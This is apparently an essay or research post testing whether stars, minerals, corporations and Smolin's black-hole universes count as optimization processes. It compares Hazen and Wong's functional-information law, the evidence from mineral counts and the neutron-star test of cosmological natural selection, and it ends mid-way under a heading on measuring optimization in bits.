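The Big Bang left hydrogen, helium and a trace of lithium. Stars made nearly all the heavier elements, and they scatter them when they explode or shed their outer layers. These elements change how the next clouds cool. In today's clouds, dust and molecules such as carbon monoxide radiate heat away and keep the densest gas near 10 K. The first clouds had neither, and their main coolant, molecular hydrogen, works poorly below about 200 K. At the same density, the minimum mass that can collapse, called the Jeans mass, is about 90 times higher at 200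 K than at 10 K. Simulations of the first stars therefore tend to produce heavy ones, often with tens or hundreds of solar masses, which burn out within a few million years. Small stars could form readily once the gas had somewhere between a millionth and a thousandth of the Sun's proportion of heavy elements.

Composition also affects the lifetime of a star of a given mass. Heavy elements absorb light on its way out, so a star with fewer of them shines more brightly and uses up its hydrogen sooner. In standard models, a star with the Sun's mass and a twentieth of its heavy elements burns hydrogen for about 7 billion years, compared with 10 billion for the Sun. Extra helium, which earlier stars also supply, shortens a star's life too. Mass affects lifetime far more than either.

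Material from earlier stars does affect what a new star can fuse, contrary to what the same reply claimed. The cycle that powers heavy stars requires carbon, which the first stars had to make themselves. Some stars also build elements such as barium by adding neutrons to iron from earlier stars.

Later stars tend to live longer than the first ones did, but they didn't inherit their long lives from long-lived ancestors. Heavy stars that died young enriched the gas most, while a small star that burns for 100 billion years retains its material. In the Price equation, the covariance between a star's lifetime and its contribution to the next generation was therefore negative. Lifetimes rose anyway because the new stars were so unlike the stars that had supplied their material.

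Mixing also blurs any resemblance between a new star and a particular predecessor. Iron makes up about 0.13% of the Sun's mass, so a cloud of 100,000 solar masses with the same composition contains about 130 solar masses of iron, roughly the output of a thousand supernovae. If a new star is an average of a thousand sources, anything peculiar to one of them is diluted a thousandfold. Stars from the same cloud have nearly the same composition, so they resemble each other much more closely than they resemble any single predecessor.

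A few very old stars may be exceptions. In 2014 Stefan Keller and colleagues matched the composition of one, SMSS J0313−6708, to the debris of a single explosion. The star that exploded probably had about 60 times the Sun's mass, while the one that formed from its debris has less mass than the Sun. The later star received material from the earlier one, but its mass and lifetime are completely different.

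Successive generations of stars build up a stock of ingredients for later stars. This makes some kinds of star more likely to form than before, but no kind becomes more common because earlier stars of that kind did well.

### Corporations, which copy badly

Yudkowsky places corporations somewhere between stars and organisms. Corporations compete for limited resources, sometimes go bankrupt, and occasionally spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its senior staff, who can't be copied, so a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely.

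A simple model shows why loose resemblance is such a handicap. Suppose selection improves a trait by an amount S in each generation, and offspring keep a fraction r of whatever their parents had gained. However many generations pass, the total gain can't exceed

S/(1 − r)

The limit is one generation's worth of selection if r is zero, as it nearly is for stars, and four generations' worth if r is 0.75. A gene of 1,000 bases, copied with one error per 100 million bases, has an error in about one copy in 100,000, so its limit is about 100,000 generations' worth.

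Even if companies copied themselves perfectly, Yudkowsky thinks they would be at most ten generations into their evolution. If nine in ten failed each time, those ten generations could supply up to 33 bits. But people can, in one step, give a company a plan that takes a thousand bits to specify. Whether the company then goes bankrupt adds only a few bits, so he credits human intelligence with most of the complexity of corporations.

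Several commenters thought he was counting the wrong thing. Companies pass one another documents, software and methods, which can be exact copies. One commenter cited Eric Beinhocker's argument, in "The Origin of Wealth", that selection acts on business plans. This avoids the problem of the chief executive, but another commenter replied that ideas change a lot as they pass between minds. Companies may also be slow to copy even good ideas, since a third commenter pointed out that few American manufacturers had adopted the statistical quality control that W. Edwards Deming and others promoted for half a century. A restaurant chain that opens a thousand branches from one manual does copy accurately, though people still write and revise the manual.

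### Survival of the stable

Some biologists regard persistence itself as a kind of selection. In "The Selfish Gene" (1976), Dawkins called Darwin's survival of the fittest a special case of a wider "survival of the stable". On this view, in the earliest natural selection, stable arrangements of atoms simply lasted and unstable ones didn't. But he thought this process could explain only a limited amount. Shaking the right atoms together won't make a human being, and his explanation of living things starts with replicators.

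In 2017 the biologists Jan Toman and Jaroslav Flegr named the process stability-based sorting. The things it sorts can arise independently, and they don't have to multiply or inherit anything. Toman and Flegr regard natural selection as a special form of this sorting, in which a type lasts by making copies faster than they disappear. They think plain sorting is better than natural selection at preserving features that are a disadvantage now but improve survival in the long run. Sexual reproduction may be an example, if cloning is faster but sexual lineages survive for longer. But they also say that plain sorting is slower, because nothing multiplies the things that last, and they agree with Yudkowsky that it normally can't create complex adaptations.

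In 2014, the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle defended the idea that selection can work through survival alone. He was interested in the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth habitable. Critics had objected that natural selection can't have produced such an arrangement, because the Earth has no offspring and no competitors. Doolittle replied that survival is enough to make helpful features more common among survivors. Suppose life starts on a million planets and, by luck, stabilizes the climate on a few. A billion years later, the planets that still have life will mostly be those few.

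Saying that the stable survive, like saying that the fittest survive, is circular unless someone can measure stability beforehand. Chemists can often do this for a crystal by working out how much energy it would take to break it up or turn it into something else.

### A proposed law of nature

The mineralogist Robert Hazen, who had worked with Szostak on functional information, and the astrobiologist Michael Wong have tried to formulate a law based on persistence. In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) propose that a system's functional information, which measures how rare its level of performance is, increases whenever many different configurations undergo selection for some function. They mean this to apply to stars and minerals as well as to life, and count stability alone as a function.

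They describe three kinds of selection:

- *Static persistence* favours configurations that nothing easily breaks down. A mineral from deep in the Earth can last at the surface, although it isn't the most stable arrangement there, because rearranging its atoms would take too much energy.
- *Dynamic persistence* favours processes that keep themselves going by using energy. Their examples include a star, whose fusion holds off collapse, and a fire, which heats the fuel around it until that burns too.
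- *Novelty generation* favours systems that can find new functions. Flight, for example, gave animals new ways to feed and reproduce.

As evidence, Wong and colleagues point to stars, which began with hydrogen and helium and eventually produced more than 100 elements and about 2,000 isotopes. Minerals went from about 20 kinds, which condensed around ageing stars, to thousands. Wong and Hazen's latest count, in *Arrows, Cycles, and Trees* (2025), is more than 6,000 approved species.

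According to the 2023 paper, functional information can rise because the required level of performance rises or because more configurations become possible. The first is close to true by definition, since fewer configurations can meet a higher standard. The second could happen without selection. The paper also concedes that although a star's functional information arguably increases as it goes through stages, stars don't process information and don't drive further increases the way organisms do.

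### Counting minerals

In *Open-ended versus bounded evolution*, Hazen and Wong (2024) tested the law on minerals, which are much easier to count than the possible forms of a cell. They divided mineral history into nine stages and, for each stage, compared the number of mineral species that had formed by then with the number of chemical formulas that would have been possible.

The first stage has 27 minerals made from 16 elements. None contains more than four elements, and the largest number in any formula is 19, in hibonite, CaAl₁₂O₁₉. About 159 million different formulas fit within those limits, so the functional information is

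log₂(159 million/27) = 22.5 bits

| Stage | Species so far | Possible formulas | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust from old stars, over 4.6 billion years ago | 27 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 22.5 |
| Altered minerals in asteroids, by 4.55 billion years ago | 296 | 5.2 × 10²² | 67.3 |
| The Earth's crust, by 4 billion years ago | 883 | 5.0 × 10³¹ | 95.5 |
| Before oxygen built up in the air, by 2.5 billion years ago | 3,759 | 5.0 × 10³⁷ | 113.3 |
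| Today, including species nobody has found yet | about 9,300 | 4.8 × 10⁴⁶ | 138.6 |

(The numbers in the last row actually give about 142 bits. The published figure seems to contain a slip by a factor of ten.)

The score rises at every stage, as the law predicts. But the growth in actual species, from 27 to 9,300, would by itself have lowered the score by about 8 bits. Hazen and Wong acknowledge that the score rose because the number of possible formulas also grew, which added 128 bits.

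This makes the test weaker than it looks, because the number of possible formulas depends on the most extreme ones found so far. In the fifth stage, decagonite (Al₇₁Ni₂₄Fe₅) alone raised the largest number in any formula from 36 to 71, which contributed about 8.5 of the 10 bits added to the score. The calculation also doesn't account for why a formula is missing. It may be unstable, or the right atoms may never have met in the right proportions. A random set of 9,300 formulas from the same possibilities would score exactly as many bits as the real minerals.

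A score of 142 bits doesn't violate the log₂ N limit, because minerals aren't independent random draws. Atoms in a cooling melt attract and repel one another until they settle into low-energy arrangements. If the baseline includes ordinary chemistry, a common mineral such as quartz scores very low.

Hazen and Wong's method gives far smaller numbers for atomic nuclei. The Big Bang left five stable kinds in appreciable amounts, with up to three protons and four neutrons. Those limits allow 15 combinations, so the score is 1.6 bits. Today the natural elements run up to uranium, with 92 protons and as many as 146 neutrons. About 250 of the 13,524 possible combinations are stable, for a score of 5.8 bits. By this rough count, stars have added about 4 bits in total.

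A less convincing objection to the mineral evidence comes from a 2024 review, *Understanding the Role of Layered Minerals*, which attributes the rise in known complex minerals to better laboratory techniques. But Hazen and Wong order minerals by when they formed, not by when people discovered them. They also point out that many early minerals have probably been lost. Counting those would lower the scores of the early stages and make the rise steeper.

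They conclude that minerals are approaching an upper limit, whereas life may have none. The limit for minerals partly reflects their assumptions, since the last row of the table estimates the highest possible score and assumes that no mineral will contain more than 15 elements. Still, some limit seems likely, because the number of elements is limited and few combinations of them form stable crystals.

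### Critics and replies

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch attacked the proposed law in a 2025 paper, which Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025) quotes at length. Lynch says the proposal doesn't define function or information usefully, and that there is no evidence that selection keeps pushing organisms towards complexity. Parasites usually evolve simpler genomes, and animals have lost many of the chemical pathways their ancestors used to make amino acids. Cells with a nucleus use more complex machinery than bacteria to make proteins, but it is neither faster nor more accurate. In his view, cells became more complex mainly in lineages with small populations, where chance overwhelms selection and slightly harmful additions can spread. If so, the complexity of our cells is a sign of weak selection, nearly the opposite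 of what the law suggests.

Wong and colleagues had allowed for some of this in 2023, writing that a lineage can lose functions it no longer needs while the functional information of the selected function increases. This accounts for the tapeworm, but it also makes the law harder to refute, because a lineage could lose most of its organs and still fit the law if someone named a suitable function afterwards.

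The ecologist Meredith Root-Bernstein (2024), in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, objected to the phrase "selection for", among other things. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, called this objection a matter of semantics. They agree that biological selection is just uneven survival and reproduction, and say they don't suppose any agent steers nature towards a goal.

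The wording does matter in one of their examples, though. Wong and colleagues suggest that acetylene on Saturn's moon Titan might turn into graphene, a sheet of carbon that can trap hydrogen. The trapped hydrogen could help replace the methane that Titan's atmosphere keeps losing. They call this selection for the function of trapping hydrogen, but graphene is tough and would last whether or not it helped the atmosphere. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sifts balls through holes of different sizes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, green balls collect at the bottom, but the toy is selecting for size. Trapping hydrogen would be incidental in the same way as the balls' colour, unless the extra methane led to more graphene. Such a loop is possible, and NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for complex carbon compounds on Titan, but finding graphene there wouldn't prove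 that the loop exists.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) reports a more basic objection from the astrobiologist Sara Walker, who has a rival theory of complexity. She doesn't see how anyone could test the law objectively, or what a controlled experiment would look for. Hazen admits that nobody can calculate the functional information of most physical objects, or even of one cell. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions we can't calculate either, though we can still steer spacecraft through it. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because astronomers have equations for asteroids that they can solve approximately and check against the sky, while nobody has even an approximate figure for a cell that an observation could contradict.

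Since then, the idea has spread faster than the evidence for it. Wong told Quanta Magazine that the team hoped to look next at how stars make elements and at artificial life. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) applies the idea to entities inside the body, and warns that the word "function" may mislead. Hazen and Wong published a popular book, "Time's Second Arrow", in February 2026. An article about it from their institution, Carnegie Science, describes no new test. It quotes Wong, who explains the law by saying that people have tried many combinations of cocktail ingredients, and bars now serve the ones that taste good. But bartenders write recipes down, copy them and alter the copies, so the example shows what selection can do with copying, which stars and minerals lack.

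### How far persistence can go

Suppose a trillion objects form independently and the less stable half of those remaining break up every million years. After about 40 million years only one is left, which represents 40 bits of selection, and there is nothing left to sort. In Lenski's bacteria, the survivors' descendants replace those that are lost, but new stars and minerals don't start from the survivors of earlier rounds.

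This limit also applies to things that change during their existence. Doolittle's planets, for example, could acquire one stabilizing feature after another. Suppose that each new feature has one chance in 1,000 of appearing in time, and that any planet without it becomes lifeless. Out of a trillion planets, about a billion get through the first stage, a million the second, a thousand the third and one the fourth. The total is again 40 bits. If living planets could reproduce, the billion that passed the first stage could grow back to a trillion before the second.

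The limit disappears if failures aren't fatal. If each dial on the 28-dial combination lock stuck once it reached the right position, shaking a single lock for long enough would open it, which takes 133 bits. A growing crystal works a little like this. Atoms in the wrong places shake loose more easily than atoms in the right ones, so an enormous number of atoms can become ordered in a single crystal.

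In 1962, the economist Herbert Simon used a story about two watchmakers to explain the advantage of stable intermediate steps. Each watch has 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker is interrupted. If the chance of interruption is 1% at each part, a watchmaker who assembles the whole watch in one go succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. The other builds units of ten parts that hold together by themselves, and finishes each unit about nine times out of ten.

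Stars build elements in the same way. Six protons and six neutrons would practically never form carbon in a single collision. But helium lasts, so it can accumulate until three helium nuclei combine into carbon, and a fourth can then fuse with the carbon to make oxygen. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole history of the universe as a chain in which each stage opens up the possibilities for the next, but it offers no new model of how this happens.

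So persistence can build ordered things without copying, as long as every intermediate step is stable by itself, but it can't spread an unusual success. Carbon is common because the same reaction takes place in many stars, and one carbon nucleus does nothing to make others like it. If a rock or planet had an intricate, improbable arrangement that helped it last, that arrangement would exist only there and would be lost when the rock or planet broke up.

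## Universes that reproduce through black holes

In 1992 the physicist Lee Smolin proposed that universes, unlike stars, can pass on the traits that made them successful. Under his hypothesis, cosmological natural selection, universes reproduce by making black holes, and the stars that collapse into black holes are the result of many generations of cumulative selection. If he is right, the commenter who called stars products of strong selection was also right, but the selection was among universes rather than among clouds that could have become stars.

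Smolin wanted to explain why the constants of physics seem so well suited to making stars and complex matter. The standard theories of particles and cosmology contain about 30 numbers that physicists can measure but can't derive. Gardner and Conlon (2013), in *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe*, give the example of the neutron, which is about 0.1% heavier than the proton. If the proton were instead heavier than the neutron by that amount, free protons would decay into neutrons and ordinary hydrogen wouldn't exist. A common explanation is that many universes exist, and that observers can only find themselves in one that allows observers. Smolin thinks this explanation leads to hardly any testable predictions, and he wanted one that could be tested.

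### From a black hole to a new universe

According to general relativity, matter falling into a black hole gets denser until the theory breaks down. Smolin supposes that quantum effects stop the collapse and make the matter expand again. This bounce would create a new region of space behind the black hole's horizon, hidden from outside. Its beginning would look like a Big Bang to anyone inside it. Our own Big Bang would have been a bounce inside a black hole in an earlier universe.

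Smolin adds to this the physicist John Wheeler's idea that the constants change at each bounce, and assumes that the changes are small and random. In *The fate of black hole singularities* (1994), he argues that most sets of constants would give a universe only one daughter universe. Our universe seems to have at least 10¹⁸ black holes, so it would have at least 10¹⁸ daughters with nearly the same constants. After many generations, almost every universe should have constants close to a local peak in the number of black holes. If ours is typical, almost any small change in its constants should reduce that number or leave it the same, though a very different set of constants could produce more black holes.

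Selection of this kind could be extremely fast. Suppose that one universe in 10¹⁸ makes 10¹⁸ black holes and each of the others makes one. If daughter universes inherit their parents' constants, the prolific kind makes up half of the next generation, a gain of about 59 bits in one generation. Lenski's bacteria can gain at most about 1 bit per generation.

Stars matter to the hypothesis because most black holes whose formation we understand come from massive stars. In today's galaxies, those stars form in clouds cooled by carbon monoxide and shielded from ultraviolet light by carbon dust and ice. Smolin therefore expects selection to favour constants that make carbon and oxygen stable and plentiful. Exploding stars also compress nearby gas, which then forms new stars. He therefore expects selection to keep the strength of the weak nuclear force in a narrow range, so that neutrinos can escape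 from a collapsing core and still blow away the star's outer layers.

These constants can't be evidence for the hypothesis, because we couldn't exist without carbon and long-lived stars either. Smolin concedes this in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*.

### What the hypothesis has to assume

| What cumulative selection needs | Smolin's assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Every black hole produces a universe | Black holes exist, but nobody has observed a bounce |
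| Accurate inheritance with small changes | The constants shift slightly at each bounce | None, and no known mechanism |
| Differences in the number of offspring | The number of black holes depends on the constants | Good for some constants, from the physics of stars, though we can observe only one universe |
| Many rounds | Our universe has a long line of ancestors | None |

Gardner, an evolutionary biologist, and Conlon, a physicist, raise two more difficulties. A black hole has a finite number of possible internal states, and they think there are too few to include those of an entire daughter universe. They also expect a bounce to change much more than the values of constants. It might remove a force such as electromagnetism, and a daughter that different would inherit little from its parent.

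Gardner and Conlon then set these doubts aside to ask whether the process would be natural selection. They apply the Price equation, with the number of black holes as a universe's fitness and any of its constants as the trait. Some critics had concluded that the comparison with Darwin was weak because universes in this model don't compete for resources or die. Gardner and Conlon reply that the equation requires neither.

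Gardner and Conlon also prove six links between this equation and the problem of finding the constants that give the most black holes. For example, if every universe already has the best possible constants, selection changes nothing and can't favour any mutant. If all universes have equally bad constants, selection changes nothing yet, but it would favour a better mutant as soon as one appeared. They conclude that successive generations of universes would appear increasingly well designed for making black holes. Atoms and stars would be means to that end, and life would be a by-product.

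This result is conditional, and Gardner and Conlon say they don't claim that such selection is important. The result resembles Grafen's work on organisms, and Birch's objection that real populations may not reach the optimum applies here too.

### The neutron star test

Lowering the maximum mass of neutron stars should produce more black holes, because fewer collapsing cores could become neutron stars instead. The physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown calculated that the maximum would be only about 1.5 or 1.6 solar masses if the centres of neutron stars contained many kaons, particles that include a strange quark. In very dense matter, negatively charged kaons could become light enough to replace electrons in balancing the charge of the protons, which would make the matter less resistant to compression.

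This happens only if the strange quark is light enough. Smolin reasoned that its mass has little effect on how stars form and explode, so selection could lower it without disrupting either process. He predicted a maximum neutron star mass of about 1.6 solar masses. In his 2006 paper *The status of cosmological natural selection*, he reported that all well-measured neutron stars were between 1.3 and 1.45 solar masses.

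In *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, Brown, Lee and Rho (2008) wrote that a neutron star of about two solar masses or more would cast serious doubt on both the kaon calculation and Smolin's hypothesis, or refute them. Astronomers then found one of 1.97 solar masses. In *A perspective on the landscape problem*, Smolin (2012) raised the limit to two solar masses because other calculations allowed neutron stars with kaons to be that heavy. The change had a basis in nuclear physics, but he made it only after a measurement had exceeded the old limit. He added that confirmed neutron stars of around 2.4 solar masses would contradict the prediction. He kept the limit of two in *Temporal naturalism* (2013).

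*Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, a 2024 assessment by Bramante and Raj, lists 2.35 ± 0.17 solar masses for its heaviest neutron star. In 2025, Romani and colleagues measured a pulsar with the same mass but an uncertainty of only 0.11, so it exceeds Smolin's revised limit by about three times the uncertainty. Smolin's prediction has probably failed, although the measured mass depends on a model of how the pulsar heats its companion star and could still change.

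How much this matters depends on how many extra black holes a lower limit would produce. *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, an early critical review, suggests that a universe without kaon-rich neutron stars would have at least ten times fewer black holes. Bramante and Raj think the difference would be small, because astronomers see few compact objects between two and five solar masses in X-ray binaries, so stellar explosions may rarely leave remnants near the limit. If they are right, the failed prediction is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, but it was also never a good test of it.

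Defenders could also say that the strange quark's mass can't change without changing other constants that stars depend on. Smolin anticipated this reply in 2004 and wrote that it would be ad hoc unless a theory with strong independent support required that link between the constants.

His other two predictions are also in doubt. One was that few stars formed before there was carbon to cool the gas, but simulations of the first stars suggest that clouds without carbon can still form the heavy stars that leave black holes. Bramante and Raj add that the James Webb Space Telescope has found unexpectedly bright galaxies from very early times.

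The remaining prediction concerns black holes that form directly from dense patches in the early universe. A lumpier early universe could have made far more of them. Smolin replies that in the simplest models of inflation, the rapid expansion thought to have followed the Big Bang, one number determines both the lumpiness and the amount of expansion. A lumpier universe would then be exponentially smaller and have fewer black holes overall. He therefore predicted that inflation works this way. But according to Bramante and Raj, in some of the models that physicists now favour, a lumpier universe expands more.

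Bramante and Raj would rather drop these tests than the hypothesis. They cite experiments in which biologists added eggs to kestrels' nests or removed them, and the birds had fewer grandchildren either way. A change that gives a universe more black holes might likewise leave it with fewer descendants. This analogy seems weak, because young kestrels share a limited supply of food, whereas daughter universes don't compete. Daughters would also inherit the change, so they should make more black holes. The argument works only if further mutations ruin most daughters' ability to make black holes.

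Bramante and Raj also suggest that certain kinds of heavy dark matter could collect inside white dwarfs and turn them into black holes over about 100 trillion years. More than 75% of the ordinary matter in galaxies would then end up in black holes, compared with roughly 1% from ordinary stellar collapse. Experiments could detect such dark matter, but finding it wouldn't show that black holes produce universes.

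### Would other constants make more black holes?

The physicists Tony Rothman and George Ellis criticized the hypothesis in 1993. According to Smolin, they rejected his argument that a universe made of neutrons would be worse at forming stars. Such a universe would have no fusion to delay collapse, so its stars might seem more likely to become black holes. Smolin replies that their calculations mostly start with a cloud that is ready to collapse, but he doubts that a neutron universe would have many cold, dense clouds. Neutrons have no charge and radiate very weakly, so the gas would cool slowly. This argument about cooling is better than the one about carbon, since neutron gas would lack even the molecular hydrogen that cooled the first clouds.

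Winkler (2014) raised a simpler objection in a reader's letter to Physics Today, *Black holes in cosmological natural selection*. If gravity were much stronger, he argued, all matter might collapse into black holes before any stars formed. Selection for black holes would then not be selection for stars. Smolin's hypothesis allows for such universes, because it predicts only that small changes to our constants won't produce more black holes. But it then has to explain why our universe's ancestors reached this local maximum in black hole production and not a higher one without stars.

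Slightly stronger gravity is a more direct challenge, and part of Smolin's 1994 answer to it is wrong. He argued that typical stars would be heavier, so a given amount of gas would make fewer stars and fewer black holes. He assumed that the typical mass is proportional to the Chandrasekhar limit and that this limit rises with the strength of gravity. The limit actually falls as the 3/2 power of that strength. Doubling the strength of gravity would lower it from 1.4 to about 0.5 solar masses, so by his own reasoning the same gas would make nearly three times as many stars. He also argued, independently of this error, that stronger gravity would shorten the lives of stars more than the time clouds take to form them, so the first explosions would break up a cloud before it had made many stars. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

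The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin objected in *On cosmic natural selection* that a larger cosmological constant would produce more black holes. This constant describes the energy of empty space, which is speeding up the universe's expansion. In the distant future, space will be nearly empty but still slightly warm, and random fluctuations should very occasionally create a black hole. The first might take 10⁷¹ years to appear, but space would keep growing exponentially, so these black holes would eventually far outnumber those from stars. Even a slightly larger constant would greatly increase the rate at which they form.

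Smolin replies that nobody can trust present theories over a period about 10⁶⁰ times the age of the universe. The cosmological constant might decay long before then, and most of the predicted black holes would be so tiny that their formation depends on an unknown theory of quantum gravity. These are good reasons for doubt, and *Extending cosmological natural selection* also calls the physics unverified, but it still regards the objection as a serious potential problem.

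He also argues that Vilenkin's reasoning would refute Darwin, because over such times random fluctuations would produce more DNA outside living things than inside them. But DNA formed this way leaves no descendants, whereas on Smolin's hypothesis a black hole that forms by chance produces a universe, as any other black hole does.

### Would a daughter universe resemble its parent?

In *Cosmic Natural Selection*, Leonard Susskind questioned whether universes would reproduce mainly through black holes. He expects eternal inflation, in which new universes form as bubbles in rapidly expanding space, to produce far more universes than black holes do. Selection would then favour the largest possible cosmological constant, but ours is tiny. Smolin answers that we can consider only universes with a long line of black-hole ancestors and assume that ours is typical of those. This protects his predictions,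 but we have no independent evidence that our universe belongs to that group.

Susskind also asked how to count offspring when two black holes merge. His most damaging objection is that a new universe may not inherit its parent's properties. In string theory, sets of constants correspond to valleys in a vast landscape, and neighbouring valleys can have very different energies. He compares expecting a bounce to nearly preserve the energy to expecting a bowling ball rolled up a very high mountain to come down in a different valley at almost exactly the original height. Most physicists think that black holes don't destroy information. Susskind argues that, if so, a universe created inside one would have to start in a unique state, with no information about its parent.

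Smolin points to theoretical work suggesting that quantum effects cause bounces, and to a model in which the constants change when a bounce happens. But inheritance requires the changes to be small, and he acknowledged in 2004 that no detailed study had checked whether they are. If Susskind is right, fertile universes have more daughters, but the daughters are no more fertile than average. In the Price equation, imperfect inheritance then cancels the entire gain from selection, so universes are no better than stars at accumulating improvements.

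### Where the optimization would lie

Even if every assumption is correct, the optimization process would be the lineage of universes. Stars would be products of that process, as hearts are products of natural selection. A massive star would help its universe reproduce, but it wouldn't select anything itself. This would cast doubt on Yudkowsky's claim about the origins of stars, but not on his claim that they aren't optimization processes.

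Selection would also have acted on the constants, not on any particular cloud or star. Specifying all 30 constants to one part in a thousand would take about 300 bits, and the same bits would apply to every star in the universe, so there would be no reason to expect intricate machinery inside a star because of them.

It isn't obvious what the constants would be adapted to produce. The psychologist Michael Price argues that intelligent life is more likely than black holes to be the adaptation, according to Brunel University London's *Is life more likely than black holes to be an adaptation*. Others have suggested that intelligent beings might make black holes deliberately. In a reply to readers of Physics Today, Smolin (2014) called one version of this idea elegant but wanted his own predictions thoroughly tested first.

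In Smolin's version, most stars don't directly serve the supposed purpose of producing new universes, because they are too light to become black holes. The Sun will end as a white dwarf and leave no daughter universe, unless something like the dark matter Bramante and Raj describe turns it into a black hole. The Sun would be mainly a side effect of physical constants that selection favoured because they produce much heavier stars.

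## How the cases compare, and what makes optimization pressure strong

The table below compares the eight cases, from the ball in the valley to Smolin's universes. The table gives more than one figure where the score depends heavily on the baseline. The last row applies only if Smolin's hypothesis is true.

| Case | Ordering | Baseline | Bits | Recovers from disturbance | How to change its target | Alternatives tried | Gains carry over |
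|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Lower | Anywhere along 1 km | 10 to within a metre, 20 to within a millimetre | Yes, inside the valley | Reshape the valley | 1 | No |
| Collapsing gas core | Denser | Particles scattered at random; a random core; a core in runaway collapse | 10^59; 3.6; about 0 | Only once it is dense, and not to its old mass | No clear way | 1 | No |
| Steadily burning star | Closer to balance between fusion and radiation | None agreed | None agreed | Yes, for as long as its fuel lasts | Change its mass or composition | 1 | No |
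| Black hole | Denser | Particles scattered at random; all states of the same energy equally likely | 10^59; about 0 | Yes, but with a new mass or spin | Add mass, spin or charge | 1 | No |
| Random RNA, copied perfectly | Tighter binding | Random sequences | About 50 | Yes, while some binders remain | Change the molecule in the column | 10^15 | Kept, but never improved |
| Lenski's bacteria | Faster growth in the flask | Chance decides which mutations spread | 100 to 200 per line in 2,000 generations | Yes, they regrow each day after losing 99% of their cells | Change the food | Billions of mutations per line | Yes, for over 80,000 generations |
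| Minerals | More stable | All chemical formulas equally likely | 22.5 at first, about 142 today | A growing crystal does, a broken one mostly doesn't | Change the temperature, pressure or ingredients | Unknown | Only through stable steps |
| Smolin's universes | More black holes | Constants drawn at random | About 300, if selection fixed 30 constants to one part in 1,000 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 10^18 daughters of our universe | Only if daughters resemble their parents |

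The rows use different orderings and baselines, so their bits can't be read as a ranking. For example, minerals seem to have about as many bits as a line of bacteria gained in 2,000 generations, but the baseline for minerals leaves out ordinary chemistry, while the one for the bacteria already includes chemistry, mutation and luck.

Nearly every case converges on something. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment under his post *Optimization* that whether he bothers to call something an optimization process depends on whether it reaches the same goal from different starting points and under different conditions. His measure of optimization in bits doesn't capture this convergence. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* points out that the convergence has to be local, because the second law of thermodynamics still applies to the system as a whole.

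Retargetability doesn't separate the cases well. You can redirect the bacteria by changing their food, but you can also redirect a ball by putting it in another valley. Flint's test in *The ground of optimization* is whether a microscopic change can alter the target, and none of the eight cases clearly passes.

The last column separates the cases much better. Only the bacteria are known to keep their gains and build on them, which matters more than how many alternatives a process tries. A single pool of RNA contains far more sequences than the number of mutations one of Lenski's lines has tested, but with perfect copying the pool never produces a sequence better than those it started with.

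### Three things that "strong" can mean

Yudkowsky wrote that stars aren't products of "strong optimization pressures", but he didn't say how to measure the strength. The phrase could refer to how improbable the final result is, how much selection each round applies, or how much effort the process takes. People also use the related terms inconsistently. Yudkowsky's "optimization power" is a total number of bits, while the *Optimization* page on Dovetail's wiki defines power as optimization per unit of time, as in physics. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* uses "pressure" to mean effort, roughly the number of rounds times the work each one takes.

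Another commenter there imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states, one of which is best. Solving it once scores 3 bits and solving it twice scores 6, but the machine hasn't become any stronger. The commenter suggested calling the total "pressure exerted" and the machine's expected average per attempt "power".

These quantities can differ widely. Choosing the best of a million candidates is worth 19.9 bits, the figure in *How to measure optimisation power*. A process that compares only two candidates in each round, keeps the better one and makes the next pair from it can add 1 bit per round, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 rounds.

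| | One choice from a million | Better of two, for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Selection per round | 19.9 bits | 1 bit |
| Improbability of the result | 19.9 bits | Up to 1,000 bits |
| Candidates examined | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Time, at one round a day | 1 day | 2.7 years |

The single choice applies about 20 times as much selection per round and involves 500 times as many candidates. But the repeated process can overtake it after 20 rounds and only 40 candidates. Getting 1,000 bits from a single choice would take about 10^301 candidates.

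The advantage depends on keeping nearly all of the earlier gains. The formula for imperfect inheritance, S/(1 − r), gives a rough idea of how much can be lost before the advantage disappears. If each round loses 6% of what came before, the total never exceeds about 17 bits, so even a million rounds would achieve less than the single choice.

Living populations need large numbers as well as many generations, because helpful mutations can be rare. If copying is perfect, dividing a budget of a million candidates into rounds of three would give the highest theoretical total, about 528,000 bits. But this assumes that good variants are common enough for every group of three to offer a real improvement. If only one mutation in a million helps, such a group will almost never contain one.

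A process can expend enormous effort without adding many bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's measure imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. The AI could vaporize the coin, then capture a star's entire energy output to keep checking that the coin was gone, and still score only about 1 bit. Lenski's laboratory discards 99% of its bacteria every day, but this adds no bits because it discards them at random.

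For complex adaptations, the total is the most useful of the three quantities, as long as it counts only selection whose effects last. By this measure, optimization pressure is strong if the selection in each round, minus what imperfect copying loses, adds up to many bits. The baseline is a population in which the same variants arise but chance decides which survive. The pressure therefore depends on how selective the rounds are, how many there are and how accurately each round passes on its gains.

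The definition is harder to apply to a slope or a gravitational field because each steers a single course of events, with no rounds to add up. As in the gas cloud example, there may also be no agreed way to describe what would happen without the slope or field.

### Objections to measuring strength in bits

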